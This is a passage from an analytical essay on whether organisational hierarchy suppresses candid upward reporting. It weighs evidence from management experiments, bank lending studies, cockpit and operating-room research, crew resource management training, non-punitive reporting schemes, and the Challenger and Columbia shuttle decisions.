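With only three divisions, the steepness index and division size, which the analysis also includes, each took only three values. An equation with a baseline and a coefficient for each can match any three division averages exactly, so any lasting difference between the divisions could show up as an effect of steepness. For example, one division may have sold products that it had to adapt to each country, so that fewer local ideas were worth sending to headquarters. Reitzig and Maciejovsky controlled for the category of each idea, but they acknowledge that they would have liked a better measure of how well each idea fit the wider business.

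The index also mixes height with breadth. A division with a single layer of 12 subsidiaries would score 12, the same as the two-layer division in the example. A chain of four layers with one unit in each would score only 10, although a report would have to pass through more layers.

The coefficient of −0.015 is also hard to interpret as a change in probability. On the same scale, being male adds 0.72, which is implausibly large for a difference in how often men and women forward ideas. The cause is probably the treatment of age. The first step of the analysis estimates that a manager becomes 17 percentage points less likely to forward an idea with each year of age, but the data follow each manager only over the two years of the campaign. Extending that decline to managers decades apart in age creates enormous gaps between them, and the second step adjusts for length of service but not for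 age. If managers with the same length of service were one month younger for each extra point of steepness, that alone could produce the whole effect. A single-step estimate, which should be less exposed to this problem, gave a consistent but statistically weaker result.

Even a solid effect of steepness would not show that managers distort what they tell their bosses. The log shows which ideas managers forwarded, not what they thought of them, so a manwho forwarded few may honestly have seen little value in the others. The company had also asked for ideas, and the managers hadn't written them, so a suggestion for better packaging didn't embarrass the manager or bring the boss bad news. If extra layers hold back even welcome information, they might hold back unwelcome information more. But they might also hold it back less, because managers usually have a duty to report a fire or a missed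 deadline and no duty to pass on an idea about packaging.

The study also has no measure of what a superior could do to a manager, so it is about steepness and provides little evidence for or against the graded claim.

### Fines and fees in the laboratory

To find out why managers might hold ideas back, Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran an experiment with 60 students. Each student played a manager with either one superior or two, one above the other. Each round, the student saw ten ideas, five of them worth pursuing, but was given only a rough range for each idea's quality. Learning an idea's exact quality cost 30 units of experimental money. Students had 180 units per round, enough to check six ideas, and could keep what they didn't spend.

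A computer played the superiors. They reassessed every idea from scratch, had only 60 units each to spend on it, and made the final decision at random when they couldn't tell whether an idea was good. Everyone in the hierarchy shared the firm's profit equally, and that profit fell whenever the firm rejected a good idea or adopted a bad one.

After 20 identical rounds, one group continued unchanged for another 20. A second group paid a fine of 400 units each time they passed a bad idea upward, to represent fear of criticism. A third paid a fee of 200 units for every idea they passed upward, good or bad, to represent lack of control.

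| Condition | Average number of ideas passed up | Change when a second superior is added |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 5.68 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Fine for passing up bad ideas | 5.43 | −0.10 |
| Fee for every idea | 4.40 | −2.02 |

The last column combines the regression's estimate for the base case, 0.135, with its estimates of how the fine and the fee changed the effect of a second superior, which were −0.235 and −2.150. The first of those interactions is significant only at the 10 per cent level and the second at the 1 per cent level. (The averages don't fit the regression exactly, possibly because they cover different rounds.)

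An extra layer of hierarchy affected students about nine times as much under the fee as under the fine. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that fear of negative feedback plays a minor role. This fits poorly with the SNAFU principle, which rests on punishment. If the same holds in companies, a chief executive who promises not to punish mistakes will recover few of the missing ideas, and would do better to reduce the follow-up work or let managers decide more for themselves.

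But students could avoid the fine more easily than the fee. A student who checked six ideas, found five good ones and sent only those upward would have paid no fines and 1,000 units in fees. A fine for mistakes that students couldn't prevent might have had a larger effect. Losing 400 units is also a mild substitute for a boss's anger or a lost promotion. Reitzig and Maciejovsky chose money because shame and fear of speaking up are harder to reproduce in a laboratory and vary a lot between people.

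More importantly, the fine was a poor test of the SNAFU principle because it punished students for recommending a bad idea, whereas Celine's subordinates fear punishment for telling the truth. A fine only for being wrong gives people a reason to check their facts, so it isn't surprising that it did little damage. The fine was also the same size whether a student had one superior or two. The experiment therefore varied the steepness of the hierarchy but not power, and it doesn't test whether bad news travels upward less truthfully as the power gap grows.

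The fee represents the time a manager spends answering questions about an idea, but the regression suggests that it also captured a lack of control. With one superior, students who paid the fee sent up no fewer ideas than the base group. They sent up fewer when there was a second superior. In the model behind the experiment, the first superior must also pay a fee to send an idea further up, and therefore sends none. The students were paying to submit ideas that would never get past the first superior, and they could learn this from their earnings in earlier rounds. This is close to the futility that employees describe in surveys.

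Sah and Stiglitz's prediction fit the results better in an earlier pilot with engineering and science students. With no fines or fees, these students passed more ideas upward when the hierarchy was steeper, because they saw the value of a second check. Fines and fees discouraged them too.

### Later evidence on layers

*The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection* (Keum and See, 2017) partly confirms the result and gives a reason to worry less about it. Keum and See asked 101 adults to think of ways to protect the environment. Some believed that a vice president would monitor and assess their work, and others believed that a team of equals would assess it. The first group averaged 6.7 ideas and the second 7.8, a difference that is clear only after adjusting for the time people spent. Independent raters found no significant difference in quality, so the missing ideas weren't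 just the bad ones.

Participants then chose the best five from their own ideas and 20 that supposedly came from coworkers. People under the vice president chose other people's ideas 63 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent in the team of equals, and their selections were somewhat more original. Having a boss seems to have made them favour their own ideas less, so a superior may hear fewer proposals but get a less self-serving selection.

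Keum and See found a similar trade-off in the sales records of 16 fashion brands. The more hierarchical brands sold a larger share of the basic clothes they made, which designers mostly choose from earlier seasons, and a smaller share of the trendy clothes, which designers have to invent. Thirteen designers rated how hierarchical each brand was, so this is evidence about how closely superiors supervised the work rather than about the number of management layers.

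In *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, Liberti and Mian (2008) examined bank credit files on large companies applying for loans. The files showed both what the loan officer had found out and how the final decision-maker used it. Decision-makers higher in the hierarchy relied less on subjective information, such as the officer's impression of the company's management, and more on objective figures. In a 2006 draft of the paper, reliance on subjective information fell more when the information was more subjective.

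In these cases, the loan officer had recorded the information, but the superior gave it little weight. A superior can therefore miss what subordinates know even when they write it down. Discounting their impressions may be a sensible precaution, since a distant decision-maker can't easily tell an honest impression from a flattering one, but it also gives loan officers less reason to record them next time.

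*How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (2019) provides the best evidence on adding a layer of management. Skrastins and Vig studied a state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches, roughly 500 of which gained or lost a layer between 1999 and 2006. Under a fixed rule, a branch received a more senior head if its loans and deposits stayed above a threshold for two years. The company Reitzig and Maciejovsky studied also reorganised during that research, but its records were not good enough for this kind of comparison.

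Skrastins and Vig looked at loans small enough for a junior manager to approve both before and after the change. The main difference was that a more senior manager could now overrule the decision. Branches with an added layer lent 9.9 per cent less to new borrowers than other branches did. The share of lending that fell more than 60 days behind within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2 per cent. Loan sizes also became more uniform, which suggests that managers were distinguishing less between borrowers. Larger loans provide a useful check, because the upgrade let branches approve some that they had previously sent to a regional office. The branches made more of these loans, and their sizes became less uniform.

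The damage to small loans grew as branches gained layers. Upgrading a branch from the first type to the second cut new lending by about 6 per cent, and upgrading from the second to the third cut it by about 20 per cent. This seems to fit the claim that bad news travels upward less truthfully as the power gap grows, but each upgrade added both a layer and a more senior boss, so the effect of the extra layer can't be separated from that of the wider power gap. Removing a layer didn't reliably undo the harm. Skrastins and Vig think this is because surplus staff were slow to leave, and they found improvements where another branch in the same district was expanding.

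Bad loans also don't show that anybody misled a superior. A junior manager who expects to be overruled has less reason to visit a borrower's shop and ask awkward questions, so he may never have gathered the information. This resembles Celine's burden of nescience more than lying. Skrastins and Vig say that their results can't distinguish such incentive problems from the difficulty of explaining a borrower's character to someone else.

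The harm also depended on how honest the junior managers were likely to be. The estimates imply that an extra layer raised the share of late loans by about 2.7 percentage points in West Bengal, where 1.2 per cent of survey respondents had paid a bribe for banking services, but lowered it by about 0.8 points in Bihar, where 39.2 per cent had. An extra layer makes it harder for managers who take bribes for bad loans to conceal what they are doing. A steeper hierarchy can therefore be better informed if it raises the chance of discovery, as in the expected-punishment model.

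## Rank and speaking up in cockpits and operating rooms

Cockpits and operating rooms have few layers of hierarchy, so distortion through retelling can't explain much of what a leader fails to hear. A first officer, or co-pilot, sits within arm's reach of the captain, whereas engineers with doubts before a spaceflight had to get them past several managers. Ranks are explicit, and both professions use the term "authority gradient" for the difference in rank and deference between members of a crew or team. Investigators can often establish afterwards what went wrong and who could have noticed it. Airliners carry recorders that preserve the crew's last conversation, so researchers can study what juniors told their superiors without relying on memory.

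A first officer who stays silent about a danger can die in the resulting crash, which is worse than any penalty a captain could impose for speaking up. Under the expected-punishment model, a first officer who recognised a fatal danger and weighed the consequences accurately would therefore always report it. But most odd instrument readings turn out to be harmless, and a first officer who objects to all of them will annoy many captains. In an operating room, a nurse's silence can kill the patient but not the nurse, so fear should suppress more warnings there than in a cockpit.

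### Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington National Airport in snow, stalled, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 78 people, including four on the bridge. According to *Boeing 737-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, ice had probably blocked the probes that feed the thrust gauges. The gauges showed full takeoff thrust while the engines were producing much less.

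The first officer was flying. As the aircraft gathered speed for takeoff, he said that a reading didn't seem right and asked the captain whether it did. A few seconds later, he said that it wasn't right. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there is eighty," meaning 80 knots. The first officer said he didn't think so, then that maybe it was right, then that he didn't know. Only the captain could decide to abandon the takeoff, and the first officer never told him to stop.

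The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1982) concluded that the first officer had clearly expressed his doubt early in the takeoff, although people often cite this exchange as an example of a junior officer who hinted instead of warning. It also concluded that the captain's failure to respond was a direct cause of the crash. The captain didn't have to understand the problem before stopping, because any sign that something was wrong was reason enough. From 80 knots, the aircraft could have stopped in less than 2,000 feet, even on an extremely slippery runway.

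The first officer may also have sounded unsure because he was unsure, in which case his tentative report wasn't upward distortion. He had misjudged part of the danger, telling the captain before takeoff that snow on the wingtips would come off as they gained speed. The recording is therefore weak evidence about fear. It is better evidence about the power to overrule, since the captain heard a doubt from the person flying the aircraft, contradicted it and carried on.

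### How first officers phrase a warning

In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (1986), Goguen, Linde and Murphy analysed the transcripts of eight crashes, including Flight 90, and rated how much the speakers softened their remarks. "Would you close the window?" is a softened form of "Close the window." Crew members softened their requests more when speaking to superiors than to subordinates, and everyone became more direct once the whole crew had recognised an emergency. Among 62 suggestions that needed the captain's approval, those that captains didn't approve were more heavily softened.

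In one of the transcripts, from a United Airlines flight that crashed near Portland in 1978, the captain planned on another fifteen minutes in the air. The flight engineer answered that this would "really run us low on fuel here". He stated the problem but didn't tell the captain to land, and the aircraft ran out of fuel.

Softening may not have caused the suggestions to fail, though. A junior officer who isn't sure of an idea will put it more tentatively, and the captain may be right to give it less weight. Goguen and his co-authors also chose accidents in which the crew's coordination had visibly broken down. On ordinary flights, captains may understand softened suggestions.

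An experiment can avoid both problems by giving everyone the same situation. Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, describes work with Judith Orasanu in which 157 US airline pilots read about eight incidents and wrote down what they would say to the pilot who was making the mistake. Captains read about first officers' mistakes, and first officers read about captains' mistakes. These were the kinds of request, from most to least direct, with examples about a storm on the radar:

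| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Statement of the crew's obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Suggestion to the crew | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains used commands three times as often as first officers, who used hints three times as often as captains. When the risk was higher, first officers made 47 per cent of their requests in one of the three most direct forms, up from 24 per cent, but hints were still their most common choice. In the riskiest situations, first officers hinted more when the captain's mistake was embarrassing. A smaller comparison with 28 female pilots suggested that rank mattered more than gender.

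These results support part of the direction claim, since people softened corrections more when sending them up than when sending them down. But Fischer and Orasanu didn't ask how two captains would correct each other, and Fragale and colleagues found that office workers hedge most with their equals. A hint can also be accurate. Someone who says "That return at 25 miles looks mean" tells the captain about the storm and leaves out only what they want done about it. Another 63 pilots rated the kinds of request and found hints fairly effective and commands less so, even in an emergency. But they were judging written sentences, and a captain who is busy landing may need something blunter.

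### What crews said before 172 crashes

For *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) collected cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. Somebody in the crew mentioned a danger in all but two, although many transcripts should contain no warning if fear keeps first officers quiet. Overall, juniors were no less likely than captains to mention a danger, which counts against the simplest form of the claim that people withhold bad news from their superiors.

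But the researchers counted any mention of a hazard, including those by captains and those that came too late. On one military flight, the co-pilot remarked that there were a lot of birds, the captain agreed, and the crew didn't react in time to prevent a crash that killed 24 people. A transcript also can't show what a first officer noticed but never mentioned. Juniors may notice more problems than captains do if they spend more of the flight monitoring instruments, and equal rates of speaking up would then mean that juniors leave more problems unmentioned.

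Many of the warnings failed because nobody acted on them. In 33 accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or dismissed one another's concerns, and they listened less well to juniors than to captains. Juniors raised fewer concerns in crews that listened poorly, although the quality of listening explained less than 5 per cent of the variation. Poor listening can come from distraction as well as arrogance. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed while the captain was searching for a strobe light on the ground.

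In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) studied 412 incidents and found that good listening helped teams recover an accurate picture of their situation, which made the incidents less severe. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) includes token engagement, as well as outright dismissal, among the ineffective responses.

### National deference and accident rates

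Countries differ in power distance, the psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for how willingly people accept inequalities of power. He scored countries mainly from surveys of IBM employees. Ashleigh Merritt (2000) surveyed about 9,400 pilots in 19 countries, and the power distance scores she derived from their answers correlated at 0.87 with Hofstede's.

Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008) made the link between deference and crashes famous. In an interview quoted in MPR News' *Why do airplanes crash?* (2008), Gladwell attributed Korean Air's crashes to a culture in which people have to defer to elders and superiors. The article objects that one of the aircraft was shot down, and that Gladwell ignored crews' having to speak English on international flights. Greenspun (2009), in *Foreign Airline Safety versus U.S. Major Airlines*, proposed another explanation, that first officers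 at many foreign airlines have hardly ever commanded an aircraft themselves and so may fail to warn the captain because they don't recognise the danger.

Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, tested the idea on 68 countries. Allowing for the number of flights, income per head and winter weather, they found that each ten extra points of power distance went with about five more accidents between 1970 and 2012. This is weak evidence about cockpits, for several reasons:

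- They used income to stand in for the quality of airports, maintenance and training, but where they had data, income correlated at only 0.14 with airport investment and 0.05 with maintenance spending. A country's power distance score may partly reflect bad runways.
- Their equation adds the same five accidents whether a country has thousands of flights or millions.
- Individualism, which tends to be low where power distance is high, predicted accidents about equally well.

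Noort and colleagues, who knew what the crews said, found that where power distance was 50 points higher, the odds that a junior's remark raised a hazard were about a third lower, while the odds for a captain's remark were about a third higher. This is the best evidence from real cockpits for the graded claim. But a national score measures how people feel about inequality, not what a captain can do to a first officer, and Greenspun's explanation could account for the pattern too. The researchers also didn't know the pilots' nationalities, so they used the score of the country where the airline was registered.

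Fischer and Orasanu's experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Earlier surveys had found that European crews had more hierarchical attitudes than American ones. Yet when 376 pilots from three European countries did the same exercise, captains' and first officers' wording differed less than in the United States. Whether pilots agree with a general statement about hierarchy evidently doesn't predict much about how they would correct a captain.

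### Surgeons, nurses and trainees

*Error, Stress, and Teamwork in Medicine and Aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) compared the views on hierarchy of 1,033 operating-room and intensive-care staff with those of more than 30,000 airline crew. It found that 97 per cent of pilots but only 55 per cent of senior surgeons rejected the view that juniors shouldn't question seniors' decisions. Among the juniors, 73 per cent of trainee surgeons but only 10 per cent of trainee anaesthetists reported good teamwork with senior surgeons. In a later paper, *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, trainee anaesthetists still rated surgeons' communication below that of other staff.

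These are attitudes, and the pilots may have been giving the answer their training had taught them. Amy Edmondson came closer to measuring conduct in *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003), a study of 16 hospital teams learning a new method of heart surgery. The surgeon outranked everyone else on every team. Nurses and technicians found it easier to speak up where the surgeon played down the difference in status and explained why the operation depended on their observations. Those teams also tended to adopt the method more successfully. Edmondson relied heavily on interviews, so members of successful teams may have remembered their surgeons as more open than they were.

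Juniors also stay silent for reasons other than fear. According to *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery*, junior surgeons hesitated to correct senior ones partly because they assumed the senior surgeon knew better. Other operating-room staff were more worried about causing offence or provoking anger.

Deferring to expertise is often sensible, but people can defer too much. Suppose a trainee judges a type of question correctly 70 per cent of the time and a senior surgeon 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree and one of them must be right, the trainee is right about one time in nine. Those odds don't justify overruling the surgeon, but they do justify a five-second question if a mistake could kill the patient.

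Responses to hypothetical cases suggest that discomfort keeps staff silent more than rank itself does. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* presented cancer doctors and nurses with cases of errors and broken safety rules. Between 45 and 96 per cent said they would speak up, depending on the case, and they were least willing to mention that a colleague hadn't disinfected their hands. A junior position alone didn't predict silence, but discomfort about speaking up did, and lower-ranking staff felt much more of it.

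*Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace* allows a more direct test of the graded claim, because 81 trainees said how likely they were to correct people of different ranks for the same breach of sterile technique. Of these, 67 per cent thought they would correct a nurse, 59 per cent an intern, 57 per cent a senior radiologist and 56 per cent another resident. A senior radiologist has far more power over a resident than another resident does, yet the trainees gave almost the same answer for both. This counts against the graded claim, although people may be braver when they imagine correcting a superior than when they have to do it.

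Simulations can show what residents actually do when a superior makes a mistake. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight obstetrics residents faced a supervisor whose decision endangered a mother and her baby. Some only reported the clinical facts, while others arranged them to sway the supervisor. Eight people are too few to estimate how often residents challenge a mistake, but the simulation shows that a resident can report the facts accurately without warning the supervisor of the danger.

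In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014) varied the surgeon's manner but not his rank. They randomly assigned 55 medical students to two groups and had them assist in a simulated operation. The surgeon told one group that their opinions were important, and the other to do as he said and save their questions for next time. He then gave both groups a clearly mistaken instruction. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82 per cent) challenged him, compared with 8 of 27 (30 per cent) in the discouraged group.

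That is a very large effect for a few friendly sentences, and it counts against the idea that only equals can communicate honestly, since the gap in rank between the students and the surgeon was the same in both groups. The experiment may overstate how much a friendly manner helps in a hospital, because the discouraged students had been ordered not to ask questions, and most real surgeons probably fall somewhere between the two scripts. Students who will never work for the surgeon also have less reason to doubt that he means what he says.

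### Training crews to speak and to listen

Airlines have tried to change how crews behave in the cockpit while leaving the final decision to the captain. Crew resource management (CRM) teaches first officers to question what they see and captains to invite those questions. The Flight Safety Foundation traces the idea to a 1979 workshop sponsored by NASA, where researchers presented evidence that poor communication and leadership contributed to accidents.

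Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations of CRM training and found large improvements in participants' attitudes and in observers' ratings of their behavior. The effect on accidents is much harder to measure because accidents are so rare. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one crash per two million flights would have a crash every four years on average. Even if training halved that rate, the airline would need decades of records to show it.

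Using cockpit recordings from crashes, Noort and colleagues found that crews responded better to one another's concerns after CRM training appeared around 1981, though only at airlines from countries with low power distance. Over the same period, crews raised fewer concerns. This decline could result from studying only crashes, which leaves out flights saved by a warning, rather than from a failure of the training. Suppose first officers notice a fatal error on 100 flights. Before training, 60 speak up and captains act on 30 of the warnings, so 70 flights crash, 43 per cent of them with a warning on the recording. After training, 90 speak up and captains act on 85 of the warnings, so only 15 flights crash, a third of them with a warning. The share of crash recordings with a warning falls even though more first officers speak up.

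Hospitals have adopted CRM, and surgical deaths are common enough to measure its effect. Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that hadn't yet. Surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. This is some of the best evidence that such training changes outcomes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of candour. The programme also introduced briefings and checklists, which could save lives even if staff spoke up no more than before, and the hospitals weren't randomly assigned to training.

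Smaller studies are less encouraging. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome*, orthopaedic teams got better teamwork scores after training, while a comparison group didn't. But observers counted more minor hitches during the trained teams' operations, roughly ten an hour instead of seven. Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up, then put them in a simulated operation that gave them reasons to object. They were no more likely to object than anaesthetists who hadn't yet taken the workshop. Telling juniors to speak up seems to have less effect than changing how the senior person behaves.

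### Reports without punishment

Aviation has also tried removing the punishment for reporting mistakes. In 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake some weeks earlier and had told their own company, but the warning never reached TWA. The US regulator set up a reporting programme the following year, and in 1976 it handed the job of receiving reports to NASA, which had no power over pilots' licences. NASA removes the names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can also avoid the penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

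According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots and controllers submitted 28,000 reports in the programme's first five years. More than 70 per cent involved problems in passing on information. The total can't show how much immunity encouraged people to report their own mistakes, because nobody ran the same programme without it.

Denmark provides a better before-and-after comparison. In 2001, a new law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected them from punishment for what they reported, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic service, wrote that reports rose from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in its first year. In the expected-punishment model, the law both lowered the penalty for speaking and strengthened the duty to report, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. But together they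 changed how much people reported, not just what they said about reporting.

More reports can mean more candour or more errors, because the number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report. A ward that makes 20 errors and reports a fifth of them files 4 reports. A safer ward that makes 10 errors and reports four-fifths of them files 8, so it looks twice as dangerous to a manager who counts only reports.

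Edmondson ran into this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected the better-run hospital units to have fewer medication errors, but they had higher recorded rates. Rates across the eight units varied about tenfold. A researcher who didn't know the error rates observed the units and found that staff discussed mistakes much more openly in those with the most recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that the better-run units were probably more willing to report mistakes, and she went on to develop the idea of psychological safety in teams. Eight units are too few to prove her explanation, and a busy unit could be both more open and more prone to error.

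An independent count can settle the question. Airlines can compare pilots' reports with data recorded automatically on the aircraft, and hospitals can have outsiders review patients' files. If reports rise while the independent count stays level, people have become more candid. Denmark's case is clear even without such a count, because errors can't plausibly have increased 65-fold in a year, although some of the new reports may have concerned minor events that controllers hadn't previously thought worth mentioning. (Companies that report to regulators have other reasons to hold back, so the same immunity might not work for them.)

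### Less fear with the same ranks

People can give many more warnings when they are less afraid, even if rank stays in place, as the medical students showed. But a warning prevents harm only if somebody first notices the danger and the person in charge then acts. Suppose trainees notice 80 per cent of a surgeon's mistakes and the surgeon corrects half of those they mention. If a friendlier manner raises the share they mention from 30 to 82 per cent, as in the simulation, the share of mistakes corrected rises from 12 to 33 per cent. If the surgeon also starts acting on 90 per cent of the warnings, the share corrected rises to 59 per cent.

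Listening also affects whether people speak up next time. The American Medical Association's *To err is human. To speak up?* describes research in which trainee doctors were more likely to raise a concern if they thought it would lead to meaningful change. One of the researchers tells each new team that he expects them to speak up and that everyone makes mistakes. That should reduce their fear, but if he then ignores what they tell him, they will learn that speaking up is safe but useless. CIRAS's *Are you listening really listening* makes a similar point about reporting channels, which people need in order to speak up but which aren't enough on their own.

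An approachable captain can still be wrong, so some airlines also remove a small part of the captain's power to overrule. Under their rules, if either pilot calls for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away, the crew must do it and discuss the reasons afterwards. Noort and colleagues describe an Aeroflot crew that had no such rule in practice. The co-pilot said plainly that they should go around, the captain asked why, and by the time he agreed it was too late. The co-pilot had already spoken up, so a friendlier captain would have helped only if he had also acted sooner.

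## Disaster inquiries and the statistics of authoritarian governments

A captain may ignore a first officer's warning, but in a larger organisation the warning may never reach the person who decides. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching, but the two most senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about their objections.

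### How the Challenger warning weakened

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the warning through four levels. From the bottom up, they were contractors such as Thiokol, project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore at headquarters.

| Time | Who spoke to whom | What the listeners heard |
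|---|---|---|
| 8:45 pm | Thiokol's engineers and their vice president, to Marshall's managers | Don't launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest on any earlier flight |
| 10:30 pm | Thiokol's engineers, to their own managers in private | The same objection, with photographs of soot that had leaked past a seal on a cold day |
| 11:00 pm | Thiokol's managers, to Marshall's managers | The cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive, so launch |
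| 11:30 pm | Marshall's managers, to Aldrich | Rough seas may stop ships from recovering parts of the boosters |
| 5:00 am | Marshall's managers, to the director of their centre | Thiokol had worried about the cold, and everyone had settled the matter |

Thiokol's managers, not its engineers, changed the warning. One Marshall official said he was appalled by the advice not to launch, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, disputed the evidence. In Thiokol's private meeting, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing their case until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Thiokol's senior manager then asked the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. When Marshall asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say and that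 managers were entitled to decide.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to accommodate a major customer. NASA wasn't their employer, but it could take its business elsewhere, a form of power that doesn't appear on an organisation chart. The vice president instead said that Thiokol normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. Switching the burden of proof can defeat a warning even when nobody is afraid. An engineer who sees a one-in-five chance of disaster can stop a launch if flights must look safe to go ahead, but not if stopping one requires certainty that it will fail.

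Marshall's managers then told Aldrich nothing about the dispute. One of them had suggested alerting him, but the head of Marshall's shuttle office decided not to. Mulloy testified that his level had resolved the issue and that the cold broke no launch rule. Fear of bringing Aldrich bad news doesn't explain this very well, because Mulloy phoned him that same night to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes at sea. The weather in the recovery area had breached a written guideline, whereas no guideline covered the temperature of the O-rings. Earlier that day, managers had also postponed the launch because of crosswinds. Bad news seems to have travelled upward more easily when someone could compare a measurement with a limit than when it rested on an engineer's judgement.

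The commission found that as problems with the joints became more numerous and severe, NASA had played them down in briefings for management. After one flight in 1985, Marshall placed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to a seal, and Mulloy then waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the restriction or the waivers.

### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

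The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at different levels how likely the shuttle was to fail. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000, according to Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He also collected estimates for the main engines alone:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure |
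|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA lost two shuttles, including Challenger, in the programme's 135 flights. If the managers' figure for the whole shuttle had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. Their estimate was badly wrong, but that doesn't show that their subordinates misled them. Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure money from the government, in which case they themselves were distorting a report to a superior. He thought they might instead have believed the figure, which would mean that they and their engineers had hardly communicated.

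The engine estimates don't closely follow rank either. Rocketdyne's engineers were 33 times as optimistic as Marshall's, although both groups did technical work. Rocketdyne's interest in defending its product may have affected its estimate more than fear of a boss did.

Feynman found that standards had not slipped in NASA's work on the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. The programmers worked under the same top management as the booster engineers, but they could expect someone to find a hidden fault (a high *q* in the expected-punishment model). The comparison is imperfect, since running software thousands of times is easier than firing a booster in freezing weather.

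### Vaughan's account of Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that she began studying Challenger because it looked like a typical case of misconduct. After working through an archive of more than 200,000 documents, she concluded that the managers had made a mistake while following NASA's rules. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) summarises the argument of her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

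Her central idea is the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept as normal what it once saw as a sign of danger. Engineers hadn't expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, they investigated, found a local cause, fixed it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Several flights would go well, and then damage would appear again, perhaps slightly worse. Each decision to carry on looked reasonable compared with the previous one. Schedule pressure discouraged long pauses for testing, and following every procedure reassured people that they were right.

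Senior managers couldn't easily correct the group's judgement. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers depended on summaries from the people who worked on each part. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that specialisation, distance and the volume of paperwork can obscure a problem even when nobody is hiding it.

On this account, the SNAFU principle doesn't apply to most of the history of the O-rings. If the engineers and project managers sincerely believed that the risk was acceptable, their reassuring reports were honest. Boisjoly's testimony gives her some support. He had been comfortable with flights in normal temperatures, because tests suggested that the seals would hold at the start of ignition, and he objected only when the forecast temperature fell outside the range of experience.

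Vaughan's account fits the night before the launch less well. Even if Mulloy thought the boosters were safe, he knew that Thiokol had spent hours arguing about them and had at first advised against launching, and Aldrich heard none of this. An air force general on the commission asked whether Mulloy would have told an airline pilot about a two-hour argument over whether a wing was going to fall off. Vaughan also accepts that NASA's managers challenged Thiokol unusually harshly and intimidated its engineers and managers. She treats this as one influence among many, but it came when Thiokol changed its recommendation.

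Accounts also differ on whether anyone broke the rules. Vaughan says nobody did, while Aldrich testified that the programme required managers to bring critical problems to him. The two statements are compatible if Marshall's managers no longer saw the problem as critical. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of the book, Allinson objects that Vaughan reduces the launch decision to administrators routinely following bureaucratic procedure.

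### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked three times for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures, couldn't identify anyone, and ended the effort. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

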